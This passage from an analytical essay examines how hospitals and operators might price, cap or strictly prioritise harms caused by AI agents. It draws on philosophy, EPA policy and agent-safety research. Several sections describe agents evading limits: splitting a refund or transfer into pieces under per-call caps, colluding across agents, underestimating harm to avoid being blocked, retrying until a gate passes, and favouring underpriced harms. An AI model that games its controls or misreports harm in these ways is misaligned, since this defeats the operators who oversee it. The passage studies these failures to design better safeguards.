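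Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argues that we value different things in different ways, and that comparing their overall worth is often pointless. A woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship asks what she owes her mother and her friend, not which is worth more. Anderson thinks that where a comparison serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which good is greater. Chang replies that we sometimes need to make such comparisons. A hospital clearly needs to when it has to pick a plan. Anderson's point about obligations still applies, because the hospital owes its patients confidentiality and a dollar total doesn't record that duty.

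The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied these ideas to law in his 1994 article *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*. He called goods incommensurable if measuring them on a single scale would distort our considered judgements about them. He still expected officials to make trade-offs, but wanted them to see a rule's different effects described separately as well as any total. Sunstein later ran the White House office that reviews regulations by comparing their costs and benefits, so he clearly did not think incommensurability made such comparisons useless.

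Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reject pricing more completely in their 2004 book *Priceless*, arguing that life, health and nature have no meaningful price. In their view, pricing a small risk of death avoids the moral question of whether one person may impose that risk on another. They also argue that analysts tend to leave out benefits they can't price, which makes protection look less worthwhile than it is. Instead of pricing, they would often require companies to use the best available technology, but HSE found the same rule inadequate on its own.

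### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Many people feel that some exchanges are wrong even to consider. Philip Tetlock and other psychologists tested this in their 2000 paper *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. The psychologists called this a taboo trade-off because it sets something people hold sacred against money. Other participants read about what they called a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two sick children. The psychologists also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

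Participants thought better of the administrator for deliberating a long time in the tragic version, but worse of him for it in the taboo version, even if he chose to save the boy. Those who read about taboo trade-offs also tended to want to reaffirm their values, for example by helping a campaign for organ donation.

These results show that people can punish an official merely for considering an exchange, not that the exchange has no right answer. Better equipment might have saved other children, which would have made the choice tragic as well as taboo. Participants' reactions also depended partly on how the psychologists described the money. An operator that publishes the price its agent puts on a death can expect similar outrage, so it has a reason to hide that price inside a risk score without units.

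### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. It had priced these benefits for decades, so the decision is a useful test of what happens when an organisation refuses to price a harm.

Milford (2026), in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, describes the EPA's earlier method, which had three steps:

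1. Model how much a rule would reduce people's exposure to pollution.
2. Estimate how many deaths and illnesses that would prevent.
3. Price each death at the value of a statistical life, recently $12 million, and each illness mainly by its treatment cost and the work or school days lost.

For smaller rules, the agency multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton.

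EPA (2026), an analysis of new standards for gas turbines, priced the effects on industry but not on health. It estimated a net saving of $33.8 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. It counted tons of nitrogen oxides but described the resulting illnesses only in words. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially doubted estimates for places where the air is already fairly clean and the use of one national average per ton for places with very different populations and weather. It said it would price the health benefits again once it was confident enough in the modelling.

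The agency says that it doesn't know the right figure well enough. It doesn't argue that health and money are incommensurable, or that pricing health is wrong. Many of the uncertainties it lists affect the number of illnesses as well as their price. It also reported only tons and left out the number of deaths, which a regulator with separate limits would need just as much as one with a money scale.

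Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the agency already reported its uncertainty, using software that produced ranges for both the number of illnesses and their dollar value. Milford adds that for the 2024 version of the turbine rule, the agency used two large studies of deaths from fine particles, one covering 1.6 million adults and the other 68.5 million older people, and published a separate result from each. Resources for the Future also points out that compliance costs are uncertain, but the agency still priced them and gave only six lines to that uncertainty. This point about costs is the strongest reply, because requiring precision only for benefits will make protection look worse.

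Critics also say that a harm without a price will count as zero. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of air pollution rules* (2026), the legal scholar Richard Revesz argues that benefits are easier to ignore if only the costs have a dollar figure. The EPA rejects this. Its spokeswoman wrote, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026).

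The turbine rule is a poor test of the charge because it could either improve or worsen health. The agency's yearly estimates up to 2032 add up to between 765 tons less and 220 tons more nitrogen oxides than under the current standards. The total depends on how many large turbines of a newer, more efficient type companies build.

More was at stake in September 2026, when the agency repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. An EPA fact sheet (2026) estimates the savings at up to $310 billion. But the repeal will also increase ordinary air pollution, and Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* values the lost health benefits at more than double those savings. If that is right, pricing the health effects turns a large net gain into a large net loss. This doesn't show that leaving out the price caused the repeal, since a government committed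 to the policy could have published the price and gone ahead.

A total that prices only some of the harm can mislead in the same way. In *Carry the Zero*, Goodwin (2015) describes how opponents of a power plant rule stressed in a Supreme Court case that the benefits of cutting mercury were "only" $4 million to $6 million. He argues that this figure covered a tiny fraction of the rule's direct benefits, mostly because analysts lacked the data to price the rest. Goodwin considers it ethically problematic to price health at all, and Resources for the Future wants the agency to resume pricing it, but both object to a total that omits most of the harm.

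### Protection without a price

The law can also protect health without pricing it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that the EPA sets most limits without weighing costs against priced health benefits. National air quality standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the EPA can't consider cost when it sets them. For new turbines, the EPA instead bases limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account.

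Agencies add up costs and benefits in money because presidential orders call for it, but courts don't enforce those orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost and Benefit Considerations in Clean Air Act Regulations* (2017) explains that the orders call for these estimates even where the law forbids the agency to consider cost. A pollution limit can therefore survive even if its estimated benefits don't exceed its costs. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court kept a stricter national limit on soot even though the Trump administration had asked it to strike the limit down.

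Strong protection is therefore possible without pricing a harm, but only if an enforceable limit replaces the price. The limit also has to be workable. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required standards for especially hazardous pollutants to provide "an ample margin of safety". For many of these pollutants, zero seemed to be the only standard that qualified. Arnold & Porter reports that the EPA had issued only eight such standards by 1990, when Congress told it to base them on available technology first.

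An automatic safeguard needs such a limit even more than a regulator does. An official can give some weight to a paragraph about asthma, but a program that only adds up prices can't. An operator that refuses to price patient records therefore has to limit how many the agent may expose, or have a person review every action that could expose them.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments could test whether harms without a price lose influence. Researchers could give officials the same proposed rule with and without a dollar value for its health benefits, then compare their decisions. Comparing the EPA's rules before and after January 2026 would be less informative, because the government's priorities changed too.

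A hospital could also check how much of its managers' hesitation comes from not knowing what the records contain and who might see them. If their range of $100 to $1,000 per record narrows once they know, missing information explains part of the hesitation. If the whole range falls below about $563, the hospital can choose Plan A without settling on an exact price.

Evidence is unlikely to show whether any remaining hesitation reflects vagueness or parity, since managers could hesitate over the same sums in either case. No experiment could show whether it is wrong to put a price on a patient's confidence. Reiff argues in *Incommensurability and moral value* that values are neither commensurable nor incommensurable in the way most people think, and that we are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on the conception of morality we want to embrace. If he is right, better data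 can narrow the hospital's range of prices but can't settle whether the hospital should use a price.

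## Strict priority when harm is only probable

Someone who thinks no amount of money makes up for a death can give life strict priority, so that records and money matter only when the options are equal in their threat to life. The rule is clear when outcomes are certain, but they rarely are for agents. Nearly everything an agent does carries some chance of a death, since even a message that moves an appointment could delay a diagnosis.

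Exact ties are therefore very rare. Suppose the hospital can move its database in two ways, one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death and the other with a 1 in 100,001 chance. The difference is about one in ten billion, which nobody could measure. Strict priority decides on that difference alone, so it picks the safer way even if it costs $10 million more and is certain to expose all 50,000 records. The extra money alone comes to about $100 quadrillion per death avoided, compared with the $8 billion implied by choosing Plan C over Plan A.

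### The continuity axiom

Economists usually justify maximising an expected value with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It assumes four things about a person's preferences between gambles:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
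4. Continuity: if one outcome is best, another is in the middle and another is worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

If all four hold, we can assign each outcome a single number for its value so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value.

Saving $1 is better than no change, and no change is better than a death. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, a gamble between saving $1 and causing a death is as good as no change when the chance of death is about 1 in 14.2 million. Under strict priority, the gamble is worse than no change at any chance of death above zero, and better at exactly zero. Strict priority therefore breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some chance of death at which the gamble and no change are equally good.

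Whether that is a mistake is debatable. Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm. But he points out that many of us would happily drive to a pharmacy for a friend with a headache, even though the drive could kill somebody.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what happens without the continuity axiom. If the other three assumptions hold, people still maximise an expected value, but each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one. We compare the lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only if the first numbers are equal. With the expected number of deaths first and other expected losses second, pricing each record at $160, the hospital's plans become:

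- Plan A: (−0.00001, −$100,000)
- Plan B: (−0.0001, −$300,000)
- Plan C: (0, −$180,000)

Plan C ranks first, then A, then B. Calculating the second number still requires a price per record, so strict priority for life removes only one of the exchange rates.

Hausner's lists also avoid the problem with infinite values in the shutdown example. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between cures for a fatal disease, one with a 20% chance of killing the patient and another with a 1% chance. An infinite penalty for death makes both equally bad, but the lists rank the safer one higher. Strict priority is therefore a consistent way to choose under risk, and critics have to argue that its demands are too extreme.

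### Strict priority over a series of choices

Agents make many choices in a row, which researchers often model as a Markov decision process, where at each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and chance determines what happens next. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's result to this setting. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it, and that past events don't affect preferences about the future. They prove that two numbers are enough to represent such preferences, one for the chance of staying safe and one for everything else.

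The first number covers the whole of the remaining task, so spreading a danger over several steps doesn't hide it. In their illustration, an agent with four steps left gives up a high reward to take a safer route. From another starting point, where both routes are equally dangerous, it takes the one with the higher reward.

They also show that, if the problem is finite and future rewards count for less than present ones, some policy with no randomness is best from every starting point. Neither property is guaranteed under a cap on expected harm. Suppose a fast method has a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a death, a slow one has no such risk but costs $100 more, and the cap is 1 in 1,000,000. Strict priority always chooses the slow method, whereas the cheapest policy within the cap is to toss a coin and use the fast method on heads.

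A cap can also make the best action in one hospital ward depend on how often the agent starts work in another, because both use the same allowance. Strict priority is simpler to plan with, but Shakerinava and colleagues accept that it suits only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. Their version with a single unsafe outcome also ends the process at that outcome, so a second death doesn't count. A fuller model could count deaths, but the agent would still accept any other loss to reduce the risk of death even slightly.

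### Ignoring very small risks

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to apply strict priority to uncertain harms. A rule against any chance of the harm would forbid almost every action, and a rule that covers only certain harm would almost never apply. Most defenders of strict priority therefore set a probability threshold, such as 1 in 1,000,000, and let other considerations decide when the risk is below it.

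The choice of threshold can look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers someone who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. It seems odd that he may go to a football match instead if the chance that he promised is 27% but not if it is 28%. Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In the simplest case, the threshold is 50%. That may suit a half-remembered promise, but a hospital that used it would forbid only actions with at least a 50% chance of killing somebody. An operator has to choose a much lower number as a matter of policy, as HSE did.

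Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, almost all of them painkillers, and a rule to ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. If ten of the pills are poisonous, the chance of handing a friend a poisonous one is 1 in 1 million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million and the rule excludes them all. If each harmless pill also counts as a separate outcome, the rule excludes every possible outcome and leaves nothing to calculate with.

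A safeguard could easily make this error. If 500 patients share Plan B's risk equally, each faces a 1 in 5 million chance of death. A program that listed each patient's death separately and ignored chances below 1 in 1 million would then treat the plan as perfectly safe. The program should add up the chances of death before comparing the total with the threshold.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2018), by Chad Lee-Stronach, argues that strict priority can still give satisfactory guidance. As Smith reports, Lee-Stronach would ignore an outcome only if it is unlikely compared with the action's most likely outcome. The most likely outcome therefore always counts, but dividing the outcomes differently can still change the answer.

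Smith would instead ignore outcomes that are abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, but picking one of ten poisonous pills in a pile would not, however finely we divide the outcomes. On Smith's account, though, "one event or the other" is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two. So if a death from one of an agent's actions would be abnormal enough to ignore, a death somewhere in a million similar actions would be too, even if one was almost certain to occur.

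### Permitted risks that add up

Even a threshold that everyone accepts causes problems when there is more than one action. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill him if he is innocent, but permissible to shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%.

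Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits shooting either one alone, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

Huemer rejects this result because, if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effect of the other, as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The two skiers are not linked in this way.

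He extends the argument to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another, including theories about which goods to promote. In those theories, the problem can be reversed. Two safety checks might each have too small a chance of saving a life to be required, so a hospital that considered them one at a time would buy neither, even though their combined chance is above the threshold.

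An AI agent can accumulate permitted risks much faster than a person. Suppose the limit for each action is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a death. A hospital's agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.9 in 1,000,000 chance, would stay within the limit on every action.

| Period | Actions | Expected deaths | Price at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.0000009 | $12.78 |
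| One day | 1,000 | 0.0009 | $12,780 |
| One year | 365,000 | 0.33 | $4.7 million |

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 28%. A hundred hospitals using the same agent would have about 33 expected deaths a year, even if no action breached the limit. Yet the limit would forbid a one-off action with a 1.1 in 1,000,000 chance of a death, whatever its benefits. A money scale does better because it assigns a cost to every action's risk, however small.

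### Limits for each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends thresholds by applying them to each person separately. It bases the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 4% risk of being killed while innocent, but not to the other skier's. So shooting both is permitted, because neither faces a risk above the 5% threshold.

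The problem returns when several actions endanger the same person. Huemer accepts that this is rarer, but it would be common for a hospital agent. If the agent adjusts a patient's drug pump 20 times a day for ten days, with a risk of 0.9 in 1,000,000 each time, the patient's total risk is about 1 in 5,600. The safeguard has to add up each patient's risks over time.

Huemer's stronger objection is that a limit on each person's risk of death doesn't account for how many people die. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. An action certain to kill one of 20,000 patients, chosen at random, passes because each patient's risk is 1 in 20,000. An action that gives one patient a 1 in 9,000 chance of death and endangers nobody else fails, even though the first action is much worse. An operator that limits each person's risk therefore also needs a limit on total expected deaths.

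### Limits on a whole course of action

According to Huemer, *Moral absolutism defended* (Hawley, 2008) offers another reply, which applies the threshold to sequences of acts as well as single acts. Shooting the second skier is then permitted only if nobody has shot the first. This denies that each shooting is right whether or not the other takes place, so the paradox disappears.

Huemer objects that the combined risk of a large enough series of acts will exceed almost any threshold. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would almost certainly convict somebody innocent. Applied to all trials together, the threshold would prohibit nearly any criminal justice system in a large society. If the hospital applied its limit of 1 in 1,000,000 to the agent's whole year, the second action on 1 January would break it.

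Anyone who gives this reply must also specify whose acts count. If everyone's do, each conviction raises the standard of proof for every later jury. If only a jury's own acts count, one jury might convict at 95% certainty while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Two defendants facing the same evidence could then get different verdicts.

### Strict priority without breaking continuity

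Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected utility to defend the claim that saving a life takes priority over preventing any number of mild headaches. Smith explains that this can work if the first headache counts as 1 unit of harm, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on. No number of headaches adds up to 2 units, so a death that counts as 2 or more is always worse.

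The same method can produce a threshold for risk. If a death counts as 2 million units, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one counts as 2 units. No number of headaches can outweigh that, though enough of them can outweigh a smaller chance of death. Continuity holds because every harm has a finite value.

The drawback, as Smith notes, is that equal harms to different people count differently. The tenth headache counts for 1/512 of the first. Applied to data, the method would make exposing 50,000 records barely worse than exposing ten. The verdict also still depends on whether the operator assesses one action or a whole year of actions. A 0.9 in 1,000,000 chance of a death counts as 1.8 units, so preventing enough headaches could justify one such action. Two such actions count as 3.6 units, which is more than all the headaches they could prevent.

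Huemer proposes giving up strict priority and instead giving every consideration a finite weight, multiplied by its probability. A death can still count for far more than money, but a large enough financial saving could justify causing a death. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, keeps a form of absolutism by first removing acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. This closely resembles setting hard limits first and then pricing the actions that remain. If a safeguard applies such a filter to one action at a time, the small risks it permits can still add up.

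### Whether a yearly limit solves the problem

An operator can keep risk from accumulating by limiting total expected deaths over a period. Huemer's objection to this as a moral theory matters less for a safeguard, because the operator can set the limit to fit the amount of work. Hospitals already accept that money spent in January leaves less for December, and they can treat risk the same way.

Suppose the hospital allows its agent 0.01 expected deaths a year. If each action carries a 0.9 in 1,000,000 risk of a death, the agent reaches the limit on 12 January. To use the allowance well, the hospital should reserve it for the most valuable actions. For example, if actions that each save at least $50 would use up the whole allowance, the agent should refuse any that save less. That cut-off implies a price of about $56 million per expected death, so the agent is again trading money against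 risk to life.

The hospital also has to decide what happens once the agent has used up its allowance. If staff do the same work by hand with a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of a death each time, stopping the agent on 12 January adds about 0.39 expected deaths over the rest of the year. A hospital that gave strict priority to life would therefore keep the agent running. The hospital should compare the agent's risk with the risk of the alternative before it stops the agent for reaching a limit.

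The hospital also cannot easily check that the agent is within its limit. If the agent completed 365,000 similar actions without causing a death, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 8 in 1,000,000 per action. To confirm from experience alone that the risk was no higher than 0.9 in 1,000,000, it would need about 3.3 million actions without a death, which would take about nine years at 365,000 actions a year.

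## What an agent does when it optimises under a cap

If a hospital caps the harm its agent may do in a year, and the agent searches for the most rewarding plan, it will tend to find one that uses the whole allowance, even if it isn't malicious. It will also favour the harms that count least against the cap. An agent doing routine work may stay well below the cap.

### Why the agent uses the whole cap

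Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form of the problem. The agent looks for a way of acting that will

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total safety cost ≤ B,

where B is the cap. Suppose more harm always brings more reward. The agent can then improve any plan that stays below the cap by doing slightly more harm, so the best plan does exactly B of harm. Part of the cap goes unused only if the reward stops rising first, for example because the agent runs out of work.

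Some safeguards explicitly allow an agent to reach its cap. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a budget for the risk of rare, severe outcomes and has the agent get as much done as it can within that budget. If a step would use up exactly what remains, the system allows the step and then stops the workflow.

An agent that uses its full cap can also do harm that isn't worth doing. Suppose h dollars of harm let the agent earn 1,000 × √h dollars for the hospital, so each extra dollar of harm earns less than the one before. With a cap of $1 million, the agent does $1 million of harm and earns $1 million, which leaves no net benefit. An agent that subtracted harm from its reward would stop at $250,000 of harm and earn $500,000, for a net benefit of $250,000.

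At the cap, one more dollar of harm would earn the agent 50 cents. If the agent instead had no cap but had to pay 50 cents for each dollar of harm, it would do the same amount of harm. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) gives conditions under which a cap and a charge are equivalent in this way over a long series of decisions. A cap therefore works like a price on harm, but the price depends on how profitable the harm is at the cap, not on how bad it is.

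A defender of the cap can reply that if the hospital is willing to accept $1 million of harm, it has no reason to complain when the agent does that much. This is fair if the hospital chose the figure as a budget, but not if it meant the figure as a limit for unusually bad years and expected far less harm in most years.

The hospital can also penalise harm below the cap. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) combines a penalty with a cap, although "harm" there means replacing an answer with a worse one. The agent subtracts harm from its gain, counting each unit as 1 + γ units when the cap binds. When harm is far below the cap, γ is zero and each unit still counts once.

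*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares similar options for training agents to limit resource use. Some rewards change only at the limit, for example by giving nothing for an attempt that exceeds the budget. Others penalise resource use from the start, or raise the penalty as the agent exceeds its budget more often.

### Switching to underpriced harm

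Charging for harm works only if the prices are right. Suppose a hospital's agent, working under a $1 million cap, can save the same amount of staff time with either of two shortcuts. It can skip the privacy checks on a batch of records, which the hospital prices at $10,000 but which does $100,000 of harm. Or it can postpone a clinic, which the hospital correctly prices at $20,000.

Skipping checks saves twice as much time per dollar of the cap as postponing clinics, so the agent skips 100 checks and postpones no clinics. The hospital's accounts show $1 million of harm, but the true figure is $10 million. An agent that used both shortcuts equally often would do about $4 million of true harm before it reached the cap. Of the $9 million of harm above the cap, $3 million comes from the pricing error and $6 million from the agent's search for the cheapest harm.

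Prices that are right on average don't stop an agent from doing more harm than its cap allows. Suppose five shortcuts each do $20,000 of harm and save equal time, but a hospital prices them at $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000. The average price is correct, but the agent uses only the $10,000 shortcut. Using it 100 times counts as $1 million against the cap and does $2 million of true harm. Such errors are likely for data, because estimates of the price of a record vary widely.

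Charging the agent for harm below the cap doesn't correct a wrong price either. If each shortcut saves $15,000 of staff time, the charge stops the agent from postponing clinics, but skipping checks still appears to gain $5,000 each time.

A price of zero is the extreme case. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) scores each sequence of tools by adding the cost of using them to a weighted penalty for risk. The penalty is 4 for a high-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 0 for a low-risk one. A plan of only low-risk steps therefore has no risk penalty, however long it is. The paper acknowledges that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, and leaves that problem to future work.

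### Harms that nobody priced

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about objectives that leave something out entirely. In their model, the world has several attributes that a person cares about, such as money, privacy and health. More of each is better, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on that objective as far as possible.

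They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. The main theorem gives conditions under which the robot eventually pushes the true value of the world below any level we choose, whichever attributes the objective mentions:

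- For any level of true value, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

If the compactness condition fails, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective without this result. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as the amount of it grows.

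Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

An unpriced harm is a missing attribute in this sense. If the hospital's formula has no term for patients' distress, causing distress uses none of the cap. A strict cap could make this worse, because once the agent has used its allowance, unpriced harms are the only ones that can still earn it more reward.

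However, the theorem describes endless optimisation and gives no timescale. An agent that performs a few hundred tasks may never get past the early stage in which an incomplete objective still helps. The model also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. If causing distress doesn't help with an agent's task, the agent doesn't have this reason to cause it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several remedies. If the robot leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, any improvement in a suitable objective is a real improvement, but it is hard to keep many things constant when nobody has listed them. Alternatively, people can regularly revise the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two leads to the best possible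 outcome in their model.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect objective causes catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information. In the same model, even a short objective can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An operator may therefore gain more by restricting what an agent can do than by adding entries to a price list.

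### Splitting, offsetting and biased estimates

Small risks can unintentionally add up past a limit, but an optimising agent can also split one large action into pieces that each fall under the limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that a series of valid payments can breach the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents can also divide the payments among themselves so that each stays within its own limit.

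*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a customer-support agent that could refund up to $500 per call. The agent received a request for $1,200, which it was supposed to pass on to someone with more authority. Nine transactions broke this rule while staying within the $500 limit. The limit worked as designed, but preventing partial refunds would have required another rule, such as a manager's approval.

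Budgets can also multiply when an agent hands work to helper agents. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes how giving each helper a copy of a $1 budget creates many $1 budgets. The paper's software prevents budgets from being copied, so an agent can only divide what it has. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) uses the same principle, subtracting each helper's budget from the parent agent's.

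An early version of Concordat also accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. Sikaroudi has since fixed the fault, but a money scale can have the same weakness by design if it lets benefits offset harm. If a $1 million cap applies to harm minus benefits, an agent that claims $5 million of benefits could do $6 million of harm. The harm would be real even if the benefits never arrived, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited.

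An agent that restores a deleted file has reduced the loss, so refusing all offsets would be too strict. A safer rule is to give credit only for repairing the same harm, and only after someone other than the agent has confirmed the repair. *G-CARB* (2026) is stricter. It records whether an agent has caused a privacy, financial, irreversible, social or security event, and later recovery doesn't erase the event.

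The estimates are another weak point if the agent supplies them. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict, partway through a task, how much more they would need to spend to finish it. The tasks included puzzles, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On tasks that ended in failure, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

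These models were estimating computing, money and time rather than harm, and had nothing to gain from a low estimate. A model has an additional incentive to give a low estimate of harm if it can predict that a high one will block its plan. Unintentional errors also become a problem if the agent can keep trying. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* has the agent propose another action whenever a step would exceed the budget. If a gate wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 20 harmful actions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

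Past data can check such estimates only to a limited extent, partly because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, attackers work to make historical failure rates obsolete.

### The Irreversibility Budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a shared account that addresses several of these weaknesses. Each agent, workflow and organisation has a budget for losses that nobody can recover. Before an action takes effect, trusted software outside the agent does the following:

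1. It works out what kind of action this is from the tool and the request, without relying on the agent's description. If it can't tell, it uses the most expensive kind that fits.
2. It charges the action a high estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery.
3. It adds the charge to the balances of the agent, its workflow and the organisation, and refuses the action or passes it to a person if any of them would go over budget.

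Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and the organisation could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss over the period. On average, the organisation could recover 75% of a purchase's value. A price alert then briefly made every agent 100 times as likely to buy.

| Number of agents | Loss with per-agent limits | Share of tolerance | Share of tolerance with the shared account |
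|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | Below 1 | About 0.48 |
| 50 | $600,000 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | 9.7 times | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | 48 times | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs under per-agent limits and in none under the shared account. Under per-agent limits, each agent adds a loss of about 4.8% of the tolerance, so a fleet of about 21 agents would exceed it.

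An operator could instead divide the tolerance equally, but with 50 agents each would get only $5,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system charges 52% of a purchase's value, so a typical $15,000 purchase would use $7,800 of tolerance, more than any agent's share, and would never go through. The shared account lets one agent use what others leave unspent.

The agents used the whole budget. The system created a safety margin by charging 52% of each purchase to the budget when the average loss was 25%, which explains the figure of 0.48 (25 ÷ 52).

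The shared account also limits losses when agents split a large transfer into smaller ones. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated colluding agents that broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the $50,000 limit. The per-agent limits let all of it through, and the total loss reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared account let through $459,000 however finely the agents split the transfer, because it charges for the amount at risk rather than for each call. Also limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

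A safeguard that halts all the agents once losses reach the tolerance did worse, because it acts only after an irreversible loss has happened. The loss reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the system detected losses immediately, and 2.2 times when it detected them late.

The account reduces how much work gets done. It allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered. Once the budget ran out, later purchases had to wait for a new one. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

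The results also depend heavily on prices. When the system charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the account showed no sign of trouble. When it charged four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed value went through, which an operator would notice. This is a good reason to set prices too high when in doubt. In another test, the price alert also made recovery harder, so the organisation recovered only 25% of each purchase. Because the account still used its old prices, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

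Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the agents' purchases as random events, so no language model searched for underpriced actions. They also used only money in the study. They suggest separate charges for money, data and legal exposure where these have no common unit, but don't test the idea. The assumption that agents make the same mistake at the same time has better support. In public records of agents tested against planted malicious instructions, a single instruction triggered the same outside action in, on average, 84% of a varied group of runs.

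### Separate limits and the combined scheme

Separate limits stop an agent from doing more of one harm because it did less of another. Suppose the hospital allows 10 skipped privacy checks and 50 postponed clinics, and using up either limit does $1 million of true harm. The table compares these limits with the money cap and with a combined scheme, in which the agent may skip at most 10 checks and all its shortcuts together must stay within the $1 million cap.

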